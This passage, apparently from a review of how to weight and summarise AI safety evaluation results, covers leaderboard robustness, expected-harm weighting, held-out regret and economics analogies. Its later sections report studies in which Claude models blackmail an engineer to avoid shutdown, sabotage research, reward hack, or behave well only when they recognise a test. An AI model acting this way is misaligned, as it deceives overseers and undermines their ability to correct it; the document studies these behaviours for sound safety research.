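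For A and B, the smallest change in weights that removes B's lead is to lower the sixth condition's weight from 16.7 to 3.7 per cent and give the difference to the others. The formula counts both the 13 percentage points removed and the 13 added, so the radius is about 0.26. Huang also allows for a practical margin. If B must lead by at least 2 points to be worth choosing, lowering the sixth condition's weight to 11.1 per cent is enough to change the choice, and the radius is 0.11.

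A radius doesn't show whether the change in weights is likely. If the sixth condition represents 1 per cent of real use and all failures are equally harmful, A is the better choice, even though the equal starting weights are more than 0.26 away from the target weights.

The formula also treats all shifts of the same size as equal. When conditions have a natural order, such as difficulty, moving weight from hard tasks to very hard ones is a smaller change than moving it from easy tasks to very hard ones. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses a distance that accounts for this, and proves that the order of two models can't reverse if the difference between them is large enough compared with the mismatch in difficulty.

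Economists have developed similar measures for policy experiments. *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (Spini, 2021) calculates the smallest change in a population's characteristics that would overturn a finding. Spini applied the measure to an Oregon experiment that offered low-income people health insurance by lottery. The recipients were older and in poorer health than the national average, so the effects might differ elsewhere. Of the benefits Spini examined, the increase in outpatient visits was the most robust to such changes. *The s-value* (2021) also measures how stable findings are, and lets researchers restrict the change to particular variables.

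### Huang's study of agent leaderboards

For each pair of agents on a leaderboard, Huang's procedure has four steps:

1. State the target weights, who or what judges success, and the smallest difference that matters (here 2 points).
2. Check that both agents have results in every condition with a positive weight.
3. Calculate the standardised difference and a bootstrap interval for it.
4. Assign the first label that applies, in the order below.

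| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | At least one agent lacks results that the target requires |
| Verifier-sensitive | Expert or official labels and an automatic grader select different winners |
| Underpowered | The interval includes zero, or the difference is below 2 points |
| Target-sensitive | The new weights reverse the original order, or clearly change the gap by more than 2 points |
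| Stable | None of the above |

One of the leaderboards was SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on 500 software problems from 12 code repositories. The published score counts every problem equally, so repositories with more problems have more weight. Huang instead gave each repository equal weight and compared every pair of the ten agents with the highest published scores. Of the 45 pairs, five were stable, one was target-sensitive and 39 were underpowered. After Huang corrected for making 45 comparisons, the data didn't establish a winner in any pair.

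Changing the weights can change which method ranks first. The agent Live-SWE-agent solved 79.2 per cent of the problems and TRAE solved 78.8 per cent, but with equal weight for each repository, Live-SWE-agent scored 76.8 per cent and TRAE scored 78.0 per cent. But the 95 per cent intervals for the equal-weight scores are about 14 and 15 points wide, roughly twice the width of an ordinary interval for a score of 79 per cent on 500 problems.

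Weights can matter for more than one pair in 45. The gap between the agents changed by at least 2 points in 31 pairs, and a pair that was both underpowered and target-sensitive was labelled only as underpowered. The ten agents also had very similar scores, so many comparisons were bound to be difficult. On another leaderboard, Open Agent, all 66 comparisons among the top 12 agents were stable, though its data were too coarse to estimate the uncertainty from individual tasks.

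Weighting each repository equally is also only one option. A company that works mostly with one kind of code would need different weights.

### Adding severity

Expected harm weights each failure by its cost:

expected harm = sum over conditions of (frequency × probability of failure × cost of a failure)

Each condition's weight is proportional to how often it occurs multiplied by how much harm a failure there causes. If the sixth condition in the table makes up 1 per cent of use, B causes less expected harm than A when a failure there is more than 3.8 times as harmful as a failure elsewhere. If it makes up 0.1 per cent, a failure there has to be more than about 38 times as harmful.

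Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, illustrate the first two factors with the model Claude 3 Haiku. They multiplied the share of harmful requests that it didn't refuse in a benchmark by how common each kind of request was in a collection of real conversations:

| Kind of request | Not refused (%) | Share of queries (%) | Expected failures per 100,000 queries |
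|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 4.9 | 0.14 | 7 |
| Violence or extremism | 19.4 | 0.79 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2 | 5.93 | 901 |

The last column follows from Yu and colleagues' formula. They print about 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, which reverses the order the formula gives and appears to be an error.

Even the corrected figures may be far from the real rates, because benchmark prompts are often harder than ordinary requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult mental-health tests don't represent average use. Multiplying such a rate by the share of conversations that involve mental health would overstate how often failures occur.

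When researchers compare two methods for the same use, they must weight each setting by the same frequency for both. Yu and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol causes about 14 times as much potential harm as Claude Sonnet 5 in conversations with US teenagers about suicide attempts, although both gave inadequate responses 12.5 per cent of the time. Most of the gap comes from the assumed platform shares, which were 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. The estimate helps to decide where an improvement would reach the most people, but it doesn't give a school a reason to prefer the less popular model.

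Severity is harder to establish than frequency. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify their levels. *HALF* (2025), a fairness benchmark, assigns weights of 3, 2 and 1 to severe, moderate and mild areas of use. It moves an application to a higher level if the context warrants it, so translation becomes severe when a hospital uses it for consent forms. A ratio of 3 to 1 may suit these applications, but it is much too small for comparing a rude answer with help for a mass-casualty attack.

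Averaging costs on a logarithmic scale can also understate expected harm. Yu and colleagues roughly estimate a company's annual liability for copyright violations at about $10,000, using a typical loss of $31,591 per case, averaged on a logarithmic scale. Their high-severity figure, two standard deviations above that average, is $2.9 million per case. If losses follow a log-normal distribution with these values, the ordinary mean is about $400,000 per case. Expected harm depends on the ordinary mean, so the annual estimate should be about 13 times higher.

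### When people disagree about the weights

A team doesn't need exact weights if the same method wins under all plausible ones. When comparing A and B, people who put the sixth condition's weight anywhere between 5 and 30 per cent can agree on B. If their estimates run from 1 to 10 per cent, the choice depends on who is right, and the team knows it needs to investigate that weight.

*Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) reports results in this way for programs that choose skills for AI agents, varying the balance between two kinds of query. One program led when the second kind had no weight, and another led whenever that kind had at least half the weight. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment-banking work, tripled the weight of each category of grading criteria in turn. The only change in the ranking was that the third and fourth models, which originally scored 53.6 and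 53.2 per cent, sometimes swapped places.

With many conditions, trying every combination of weights is impractical. Researchers can instead limit how far the weights move and find the worst result within that limit. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) does this for groups of similar tasks, and notes that the test doesn't cover tasks missing from the benchmark.

Suppose a team starts by weighting all conditions equally for both A and B, then allows up to 10 percentage points of weight to move between conditions. The most harmful shift for both methods is from the third condition, where they do best, to the sixth, where they do worst. It raises A's average from 11.0 to 14.5 per cent and B's from 7.5 to 8.3. If the team allows any weights, the most harmful choice puts all the weight on the sixth condition, and the averages become 38 and 12 per cent. Comparing methods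 by their worst condition, which suits cases where an attacker can pick the condition, is therefore the extreme case where any weights are allowed.

### What usage data can and can't supply

For ordinary use, the best weights come from records of what people do. A random sample of real conversations, like the one Williams and colleagues used, weights each situation by how often it occurs, without anyone having to define the conditions first.

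These shares change over time. In Anthropic's June report, personal matters made up around 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays and just under 50 per cent at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A sample from a single week could therefore give misleading weights for the whole year.

Rare situations are harder to deal with. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 per cent of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain no such messages about 61 per cent of the time. If the model responded badly to one such message in ten, finding 25 bad responses would take about 500,000 random messages. The share of such messages is also hard to measure. A classifier that catches every one but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of other messages would put the share at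 0.15 per cent, three times the true figure.

Standardisation partly solves this problem, because a condition can have many trials in the test but little weight in the average. A team can run 1,000 trials on conversations about suicide and give the failure rate a weight of 0.05 per cent. This works only if the test conversations resemble real ones, so the team needs a representative set as well as the difficult cases it uses to find weaknesses.

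Usage records may contain no catastrophes. If experts estimate that someone will seek serious help with a biological weapon in anywhere from one in a million conversations to one in a billion, the weight is uncertain by a factor of 1,000 before anyone has estimated the harm. Attackers may also change tactics in response to a new safeguard, so the old frequencies would no longer apply.

New uses have a similar problem, because past data give them a weight of zero. Anthropic reports that most people used Claude for conversations a year earlier, but sessions are now increasingly long tasks that Claude carries out as an agent. Weights based on the earlier conversations would have given very little importance to failures that occur only in such tasks. A team that expects new uses has to estimate their weights from its own plans, and test the new conditions before it can apply those weights.

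## Which summaries best predict results in new conditions?

Researchers can apply target weights only to conditions they have tested. To find out how well a summary works in other conditions, they can hide some of their results, use the summary to choose a method based on the rest, and check that choice against the hidden results. Tipton and Mamakos (2023) similarly argue that researchers should design randomised experiments to predict effects on people who weren't in the experiment, instead of testing a hypothesis about the average effect, because policymakers apply the results to those people.

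### Measuring regret

A held-out test of a summary has four steps:

1. Hide every result from one family of conditions, such as one failure type or one line of models.
2. Use the summary to choose a method from the remaining results.
3. Record the regret of that choice in the hidden family.
4. Repeat this for each family and average the regrets.

The regret measures how much worse the choice is than the best method available:

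regret = loss with the chosen method − loss with the best available method

The loss is whatever the team wants to keep low, such as the rate of misbehaviour.

Africa and Mani's consistency-training study has enough published results for a small example. Suppose a team can use ACT, use BCT or do nothing, and knows the average change in misbehaviour for three of the four failure types. The mean rule picks the option with the best average across those three types. The win-count rule picks the option that beats each of the others in at least two of them. The worst-case rule picks the option with the best result in its worst failure type. The figures in brackets are changes in percentage points.

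| Hidden failure type | Choice by mean or win count | Choice by worst case | Best option | Regret, mean or win count | Regret, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | BCT (−48.5) | Nothing (0) | ACT (−55.2) | 6.7 | 55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | BCT (−17.5) | Nothing (0) | BCT (−17.5) | 0 | 17.5 |
| Spurious correlations | BCT (−13.2) | Nothing (0) | BCT (−13.2) | 0 | 13.2 |
| Sycophancy | BCT (+10.0) | BCT (+10.0) | Nothing (0) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
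| Average | | | | 4.2 | 24.0 |

The worst-case rule usually rejects both methods because they increase sycophancy, so it gives up most of the benefits. But when sycophancy is the hidden failure type, the other results don't reveal the danger, so this rule picks BCT too and doesn't prevent the one harmful choice.

A hierarchical model would also rank BCT first here, because BCT has the best average effect. The model's advantage is that it can estimate the risk of harm. BCT's effects on the three visible failure types have a mean of −26.4 points and a standard deviation of 19.3. With the correction for a small number of conditions, they imply about an 18 per cent chance that BCT makes a fourth failure type worse. That figure is very rough, since the matching 95 per cent prediction interval runs from −122 to +69 points and no rate can fall by more than 100.

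The loss has to match the purpose of the choice. The table uses the average change in misbehaviour, which suits a team that wants to minimise the total number of incidents. A team that mainly fears a large increase would compare the rules' worst outcomes, which are all +10 points. A team that only needs to know whether a method helps or harms would count how often each rule picks a harmful method, which is one time in four for every rule. The mean rule is much better than the worst-case rule on the first loss and no better on the other two, but four failure types are too few to establish that this pattern is general.

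### Why hide whole families?

Hiding random cells of the grid makes prediction too easy. If a team hid a few sycophancy runs at random, the others would still show that BCT tends to increase sycophancy. The team would learn how well it can fill gaps in its grid, but not how well it can predict a new type of failure.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes BenchPress, a program that fills in a language model's missing scores on many benchmarks from its results on only five. The typical error was 3.9 points. The program put two models in the right order on a benchmark about 88 per cent of the time when their true scores differed by at least two points, and 92 per cent of the time when they differed by at least five. This could save a great deal of testing. But the program had other models' scores on the benchmarks it was predicting, so the result doesn't show that anyone could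 predict scores on a new kind of benchmark.

Related models can also make a prediction method look better than it is. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (2025) examined formulas for predicting which pretrained image model will work best on a new dataset. The standard test includes larger and smaller versions of the same designs, and one large model, ResNet-152, came first on eight of the ten datasets. A fixed ranking based mostly on model size scored 0.91 for agreement with the true rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the best formula scored 0.57. A held-out test of summaries should therefore include a simple rule such as "always use the standard method", to check that a summary predicts better than the rule does.

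Teams may also need to hold out whole model families, because a model's earlier training can change what it learns from a safety intervention. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about a specification of how they should behave. Two models could then adopt different values after identical alignment training, depending on which specification the documents had described. Results from several versions of one model may therefore poorly predict results for another developer's model.

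### DomainBed

Machine-learning researchers who study domain generalisation have used this kind of test for years. They try to train image classifiers that work on unfamiliar kinds of image. The dataset PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A researcher trains a classifier on three of these domains and tests it on the fourth.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared nine methods on seven such datasets, using shared software called DomainBed. They held out each domain in turn, tried 20 combinations of settings for each method, and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. One of the nine methods was ordinary training on all the available domains together, and the other eight were meant to generalise better.

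They also compared three ways of choosing a method's settings:

- **Training-domain validation** picks the settings that work best on spare images from the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** hides each training domain in turn and picks the settings with the best average on the hidden ones.
- **Oracle selection** uses spare images from the test domain itself, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

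| How settings were chosen | Ordinary training (% correct) | Best of the other eight (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| Oracle selection | 68.9 | 69.4 |

No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list for four of the datasets. They suspect that a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning explain this, and they note that the specialised methods might improve with the same techniques.

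Leave-one-domain-out validation did worst, but about four fifths of its disadvantage for ordinary training comes from one dataset, Colored MNIST, where accuracy fell from 52.0 to 34.2 per cent. On the other six datasets, the average disadvantage was 0.8 points. Colored MNIST has only three domains, and the link between a digit's colour and its label differs between them. With one domain reserved for the final test and another hidden for validation, only one is left for training. Hiding a domain is a poor way to choose settings when it removes half of the training data, but the result counts less against held-out testing when more domains are available.

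Oracle selection, which uses data from the target setting to choose a model, improved the results of ordinary training by about two points overall and by 5.5 points on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras in different places. Even a small test in the target setting can therefore be more useful than a better summary of results from elsewhere.

The published accuracies can also be used to compare summaries. The following figures come from hiding each of the seven datasets in turn, using each summary of the results on the other six (with training-domain validation) to choose one of the nine methods, and comparing that method with the best one on the hidden dataset.

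| Rule for choosing a method | Average regret (points) |
|---|---|
| Highest mean accuracy | 1.2 |
| Best average rank | 1.2 |
| Highest accuracy on its worst dataset | 1.2 |
| Random choice | 1.3 |
| Always ordinary training | 0.8 |

All three summaries were barely better than a random choice, and worse than always using the simplest method. One reason is that the methods were almost equally good, so which one came first was largely due to chance. Another is that a method looks better when its worst dataset is the hidden one, which is a known weakness of hiding one dataset at a time. For example, CORAL had the best mean and average rank when Terra Incognita was hidden, but did 2.9 points worse than the best method on that dataset. The regrets are also slightly too high for every rule, because the best of nine measured accuracies usually includes some luck.

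Average win rates and Bradley–Terry scores would lead to the same choices as average rank here, because Shchur and colleagues prove that all three give the same order on a complete grid.

Newer results don't settle whether specialised methods are better. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8 per cent accuracy on PACS for ordinary training and up to 87.3 for newer methods. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already reached 85.7 with ordinary training, and using their figure would more than halve the gap. The remaining difference is meaningful only if all the methods started from equally good pretrained networks.

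*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the domains in standard benchmarks are not clearly separate, and that the large model CLIP does well on them without special training, possibly because its training data already included similar images. A domain held out for testing may therefore not be new to the model. Safety tests have the same problem once their scenarios appear online and enter the training data of later models.

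### Do scores and rankings carry over to new datasets?

Rankings usually predict results in new conditions better than scores do. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reviews the evidence for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other image collections. But a model's accuracy on ImageNet does not reliably predict its accuracy on those collections, because accuracy depends heavily on where the images come from. A developer can therefore use ImageNet to choose between two models, but not to predict how many mistakes the chosen model will make on other images.

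*SHELF* (2026) tested whether artificial data ranks models the same way natural data does. It ranked 24 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, by how well they identified the subjects of artificially generated library material, and compared this ranking with their rankings on two natural collections. The two natural rankings had a rank correlation of 0.958. The artificial ranking agreed with them less closely. In an earlier comparison with fewer models, its correlations with them were 0.877 and 0.777.

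The researchers then registered a stricter test that used four versions of the task. At least three versions had to reach a correlation of 0.6 with both natural collections, and the intervals had to exclude zero. All four versions passed, although the researchers already knew one of the results. A safety team that uses artificial conversations could run a similar check on a few real ones.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) points out that models that do well on familiar data tend to do well on all unfamiliar data too, so any two unfamiliar test sets will appear to agree on how models rank. It therefore removes the part of each score that performance on familiar data can predict, and correlates what is left. This partial correlation shows whether success on one unfamiliar test helps predict success on another, beyond what performance on familiar data already predicts.

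This is one reason to be cautious about applying results on model rankings to safety interventions. A general difference in ability can keep two models in the same order on most tests, but interventions may have no such common factor. Even the direction of BCT's effect didn't carry over from reward hacking to sycophancy.

Researchers can check the stability of a ranking without new data by randomly splitting their conditions into two halves and comparing the rankings. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for data tables that contain text, explains why this check is conservative. If both halves are independent samples from the same population, each half's ranking agrees better with the population's true ranking than with the other half's, because the two halves contain separate errors. The check doesn't show whether the ranking would hold in a different population.

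Making test conditions more varied can improve a ranking more than adding conditions. Hardy and colleagues calculate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a ranking of language models across diverse agent tasks from about 0.44 to 0.75. This is because each benchmark favours some models, and these advantages average out only over several benchmarks. The figures are projections from a fitted statistical model, on the assumption that a new benchmark would resemble the existing nine.

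### Predicting the next winner

Painsky (2026), in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, directly studies how to predict which method will come first on a future dataset. The usual estimate is the share of past datasets on which a method won. Painsky argues that second and lower places contain useful information too, and estimates the probability of winning as

(w₁ × first places + w₂ × second places + …) / number of datasets

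The weights add up to 1, and a win count is the special case where w₁, the weight on first place, is 1. Suppose method A comes first on one of five datasets and second on the other four, while method B comes first on two and third on the other three. B has more wins, but A might be as likely to win on a new dataset, because two of its second places could have been narrow losses.

Giving credit for second place can also be wrong. A method that always comes second will never win, however much credit it gets. To guard against such cases, Painsky derives a cautious weight for first places when only the top two places count. With n datasets it is

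w₁ = 1 − 1/(2n + 2)

For methods A and B in the six-condition table, n is 6 and w₁ is 13/14. A has five wins and one second place, so its estimated chance of winning in a new condition is 79 per cent, compared with its observed win rate of 83 per cent. The correction is small and shrinks as the number of datasets grows. Painsky also describes a more flexible version that chooses the weights from the data, and reports that the approach predicts winners significantly better than existing methods in simulated and real examples.

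*What are the best systems?* (2022) recommends the Kemeny consensus, the overall ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the rankings on individual tasks. In its experiments on language tasks, this method was more reliable and robust than ranking by mean score, and often ranked a different system first.

These studies support using ranks to predict ranks, but provide little support for using them to predict harm. Painsky's estimate would still favour A, even though one very bad condition gives A a higher average rate of misbehaviour.

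### Development programmes

Economists have more experience predicting the effect of an intervention in a new place. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2019) used 635 evaluations of 20 types of development programme, such as cash payments, school meals and treatment for parasitic worms. Vivalt grouped the results by programme and outcome, fitted a hierarchical model to each group, and calculated how well the model would predict the result of a similar study.

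In the median group, the prediction would have the right sign 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The typical error in the size of the effect was 215 per cent of the average effect. Collins, in *Generalisability*, gives less favourable figures for Vivalt's 2020 paper: 61 per cent for the sign and an error of about 249 per cent.

Accuracy depended on the type of programme. Predictions of an effect's sign would be right at least 90 per cent of the time for only a few combinations of programme and outcome, including bed nets against malaria and cash payments that depend on school enrolment. For most outcomes of small loans and lessons in personal finance, the sign was only slightly more predictable than a coin toss.

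A large average effect didn't guarantee a predictable direction, because large effects also tended to vary more. Vivalt divided the groups into thirds by average effect and by spread. Of the 19 groups with the largest averages, 13 were also in the third with the largest spread. The probability of a correct sign was 66 per cent for those 13 groups and 69 per cent for groups with a small average and a small spread.

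Larger studies would have helped little, because sampling error accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation. Knowing more about the studies sometimes helped a great deal. The best single variable explained about two thirds of the variance between studies for the effect of deworming on weight, but none of it for the effect of unconditional cash payments on school enrolment. The published version, Vivalt (2020), also found smaller effects when governments ran programmes than when academics or charities did. A safety intervention may likewise work less well when the team that invented it no longer runs it.

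Meager (2019), in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, compared a hierarchical model with simple pooling in seven randomised trials of small loans to poor households. The trials took place in seven countries, from Bosnia to the Philippines. Simple pooling assumes that the loans have the same effect everywhere. These are the estimated effects in dollars, adjusted for local prices, per household every two weeks:

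| Outcome | Simple pooling (95% interval) | Hierarchical model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Business profit | 7.3 (−1.8 to 16.3) | 6.8 (−3.0 to 24.5) |
| Business revenue | 22.5 (4.6 to 40.4) | 14.5 (−1.4 to 43.5) |

The increase in revenue is statistically significant with simple pooling but not in the hierarchical model, because that model allows for differences between countries and gives less weight to large but imprecise results.

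The hierarchical model also estimates the effect in a new, similar place. It gave the average effect on profit about a 15 per cent chance of being negative, and the effect in a new place a 25 per cent chance. The 95 per cent prediction interval was almost three times as wide as the interval from simple pooling. Meager calculated these probabilities from the fitted model and didn't test them by leaving out each country in turn and predicting its result. The results are therefore good evidence that simple pooling understates the uncertainty, but weaker evidence that 25 per cent is the right figure.

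Meager estimates that about 60 per cent of the observed variation was sampling error, compared with Vivalt's 9 per cent. Meager suggests that Vivalt found more real variation because Vivalt's collection includes studies that weren't randomised. That collection also covers many other programmes and outcomes. A research team therefore can't borrow an estimate of between-condition spread from another field, or even another collection of studies, without checking how similar those studies are to its own.

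The microcredit data also show the danger of choosing a predictor from one trial. The Indian trial found a large benefit for households that already ran a business. Across all seven trials, these households did better on average, but the extra effect varied widely, and in some places it was negligible or appeared to be large and negative.

Both economists studied places chosen for trials, and such places can be unusual. An article on the World Bank website describes Hunt Allcott's research on Opower, a programme that encourages households to save energy. The first places to adopt it had many residents who cared about conservation, so the early effects were larger than later ones. Collins describes a bigger gap for "nudges", small changes meant to influence people's choices. Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by only 1.4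 points in 126 trials run by two US government-focused teams. Selective publication explained about 70 per cent of the difference.

### Teaching Claude Why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, provides the most direct evidence about safety training. The researchers tried to stop Claude models from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that learns it will be shut down has the chance to blackmail an engineer. The main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour across three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

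They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on artificial scenarios that resembled the test, with responses in which the model didn't misbehave. They then improved the responses so the model also explained its ethical reasoning. As an alternative, they trained it on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations were much less like the test, because the model had no dilemma of its own and no tools to misuse.

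| Training data | Size (million tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour | 30 | 15 |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3 |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 85 | about 1 |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

The last two rows are about equally good on the test itself. Kutasov and colleagues also used a separate automated audit, which tests for misbehaviour in a much wider range of situations. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment on this audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall result, with less than a twentieth of the data.

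No summary of the three test scenarios would have revealed this. The mean was about the same for both methods, and rates near 1 per cent leave little room for a difference in wins or in the worst case. The audit revealed it because it covered a different family of conditions. The audit also showed that lowering a test score by training on the test can make matters worse, since this removes the warning signs but leaves most of the problem.

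Released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kinds of training. The two models also differ in other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

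The quality of the training data could matter more than its subject. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the final step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour on the test rose to 19 per cent. A comparison of "advice data" with "test-like data" therefore depends on how well researchers prepare each dataset, much as the results in DomainBed depended on tuning.

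### Predicting results in similar conditions

The evidence on summaries is mostly indirect. None of these studies chose a safety intervention by each of win count, mean, worst case and hierarchical prediction, then compared the regrets. The two small comparisons above use published averages, and one covers only four failure types and the other only seven image datasets.

The mean is a reasonable default for conditions that resemble the tested ones if the loss is average harm. It was as good as any other summary in both contests. A hierarchical model leads to the same choice of method as the mean when every condition has been measured equally well, so its regret is the same. It can lead to a better choice when some results are much noisier than others or when a known feature of the conditions explains the differences. It also estimates the chance of harm, though Vivalt's results suggest that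 even the direction of an effect will often be hard to predict.

Win counts are suitable for choosing a method when only the order of the methods matters. Painsky's results suggest that using the full rankings improves them, especially when there are few conditions.

There is little evidence that the worst tested condition predicts the worst untested one across different types of failure. The best support comes from the study by Che and colleagues, where fine-tuning attacks almost always did at least as well as input attacks. But that result only supports predicting from a stronger attack to weaker ones on the same model, which requires knowing in advance which attacks are stronger. Different types of failure, such as reward hacking and sycophancy, have no such order.

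### Predicting results after a change in kind

Results are harder to predict for a model more capable than any tested, because the prediction has to extrapolate beyond the tested conditions. The suitable test is to hold out the most capable models, rather than a random selection, and predict their results from the others. In Africa and Mani's study, the five methods that generate their own training answers tended to reduce reward hacking in the smaller models but raised it by 23 points on average in the largest ones. A team relying on either the mean or the win count from the smaller models would have had a regret of at least 23 points compared with doing nothing.

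In a similar test with GPT-5.4, forecasts from OpenAI's deployment simulation were not clearly better than assuming that nothing would change. Both examples involve only one step to a newer or larger model, so they can't show how quickly predictions get worse over several steps.

Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models. Anthropic has used the techniques on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but the researchers have no systematic evidence on how the effects change with capability. They say the techniques may become less effective or need to be changed as models improve.

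Another problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently than it would in real use. Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose pretraining had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models couldn't have read about it. This won't work for newer models. If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, the error affects every artificial condition in the grid in the same direction. Splitting those conditions into families and hiding one at a time would then show excellent predictions, since the hidden tests would share the error. To detect it, at least one hidden family has to come from real use or from tests the model can't distinguish from real use.
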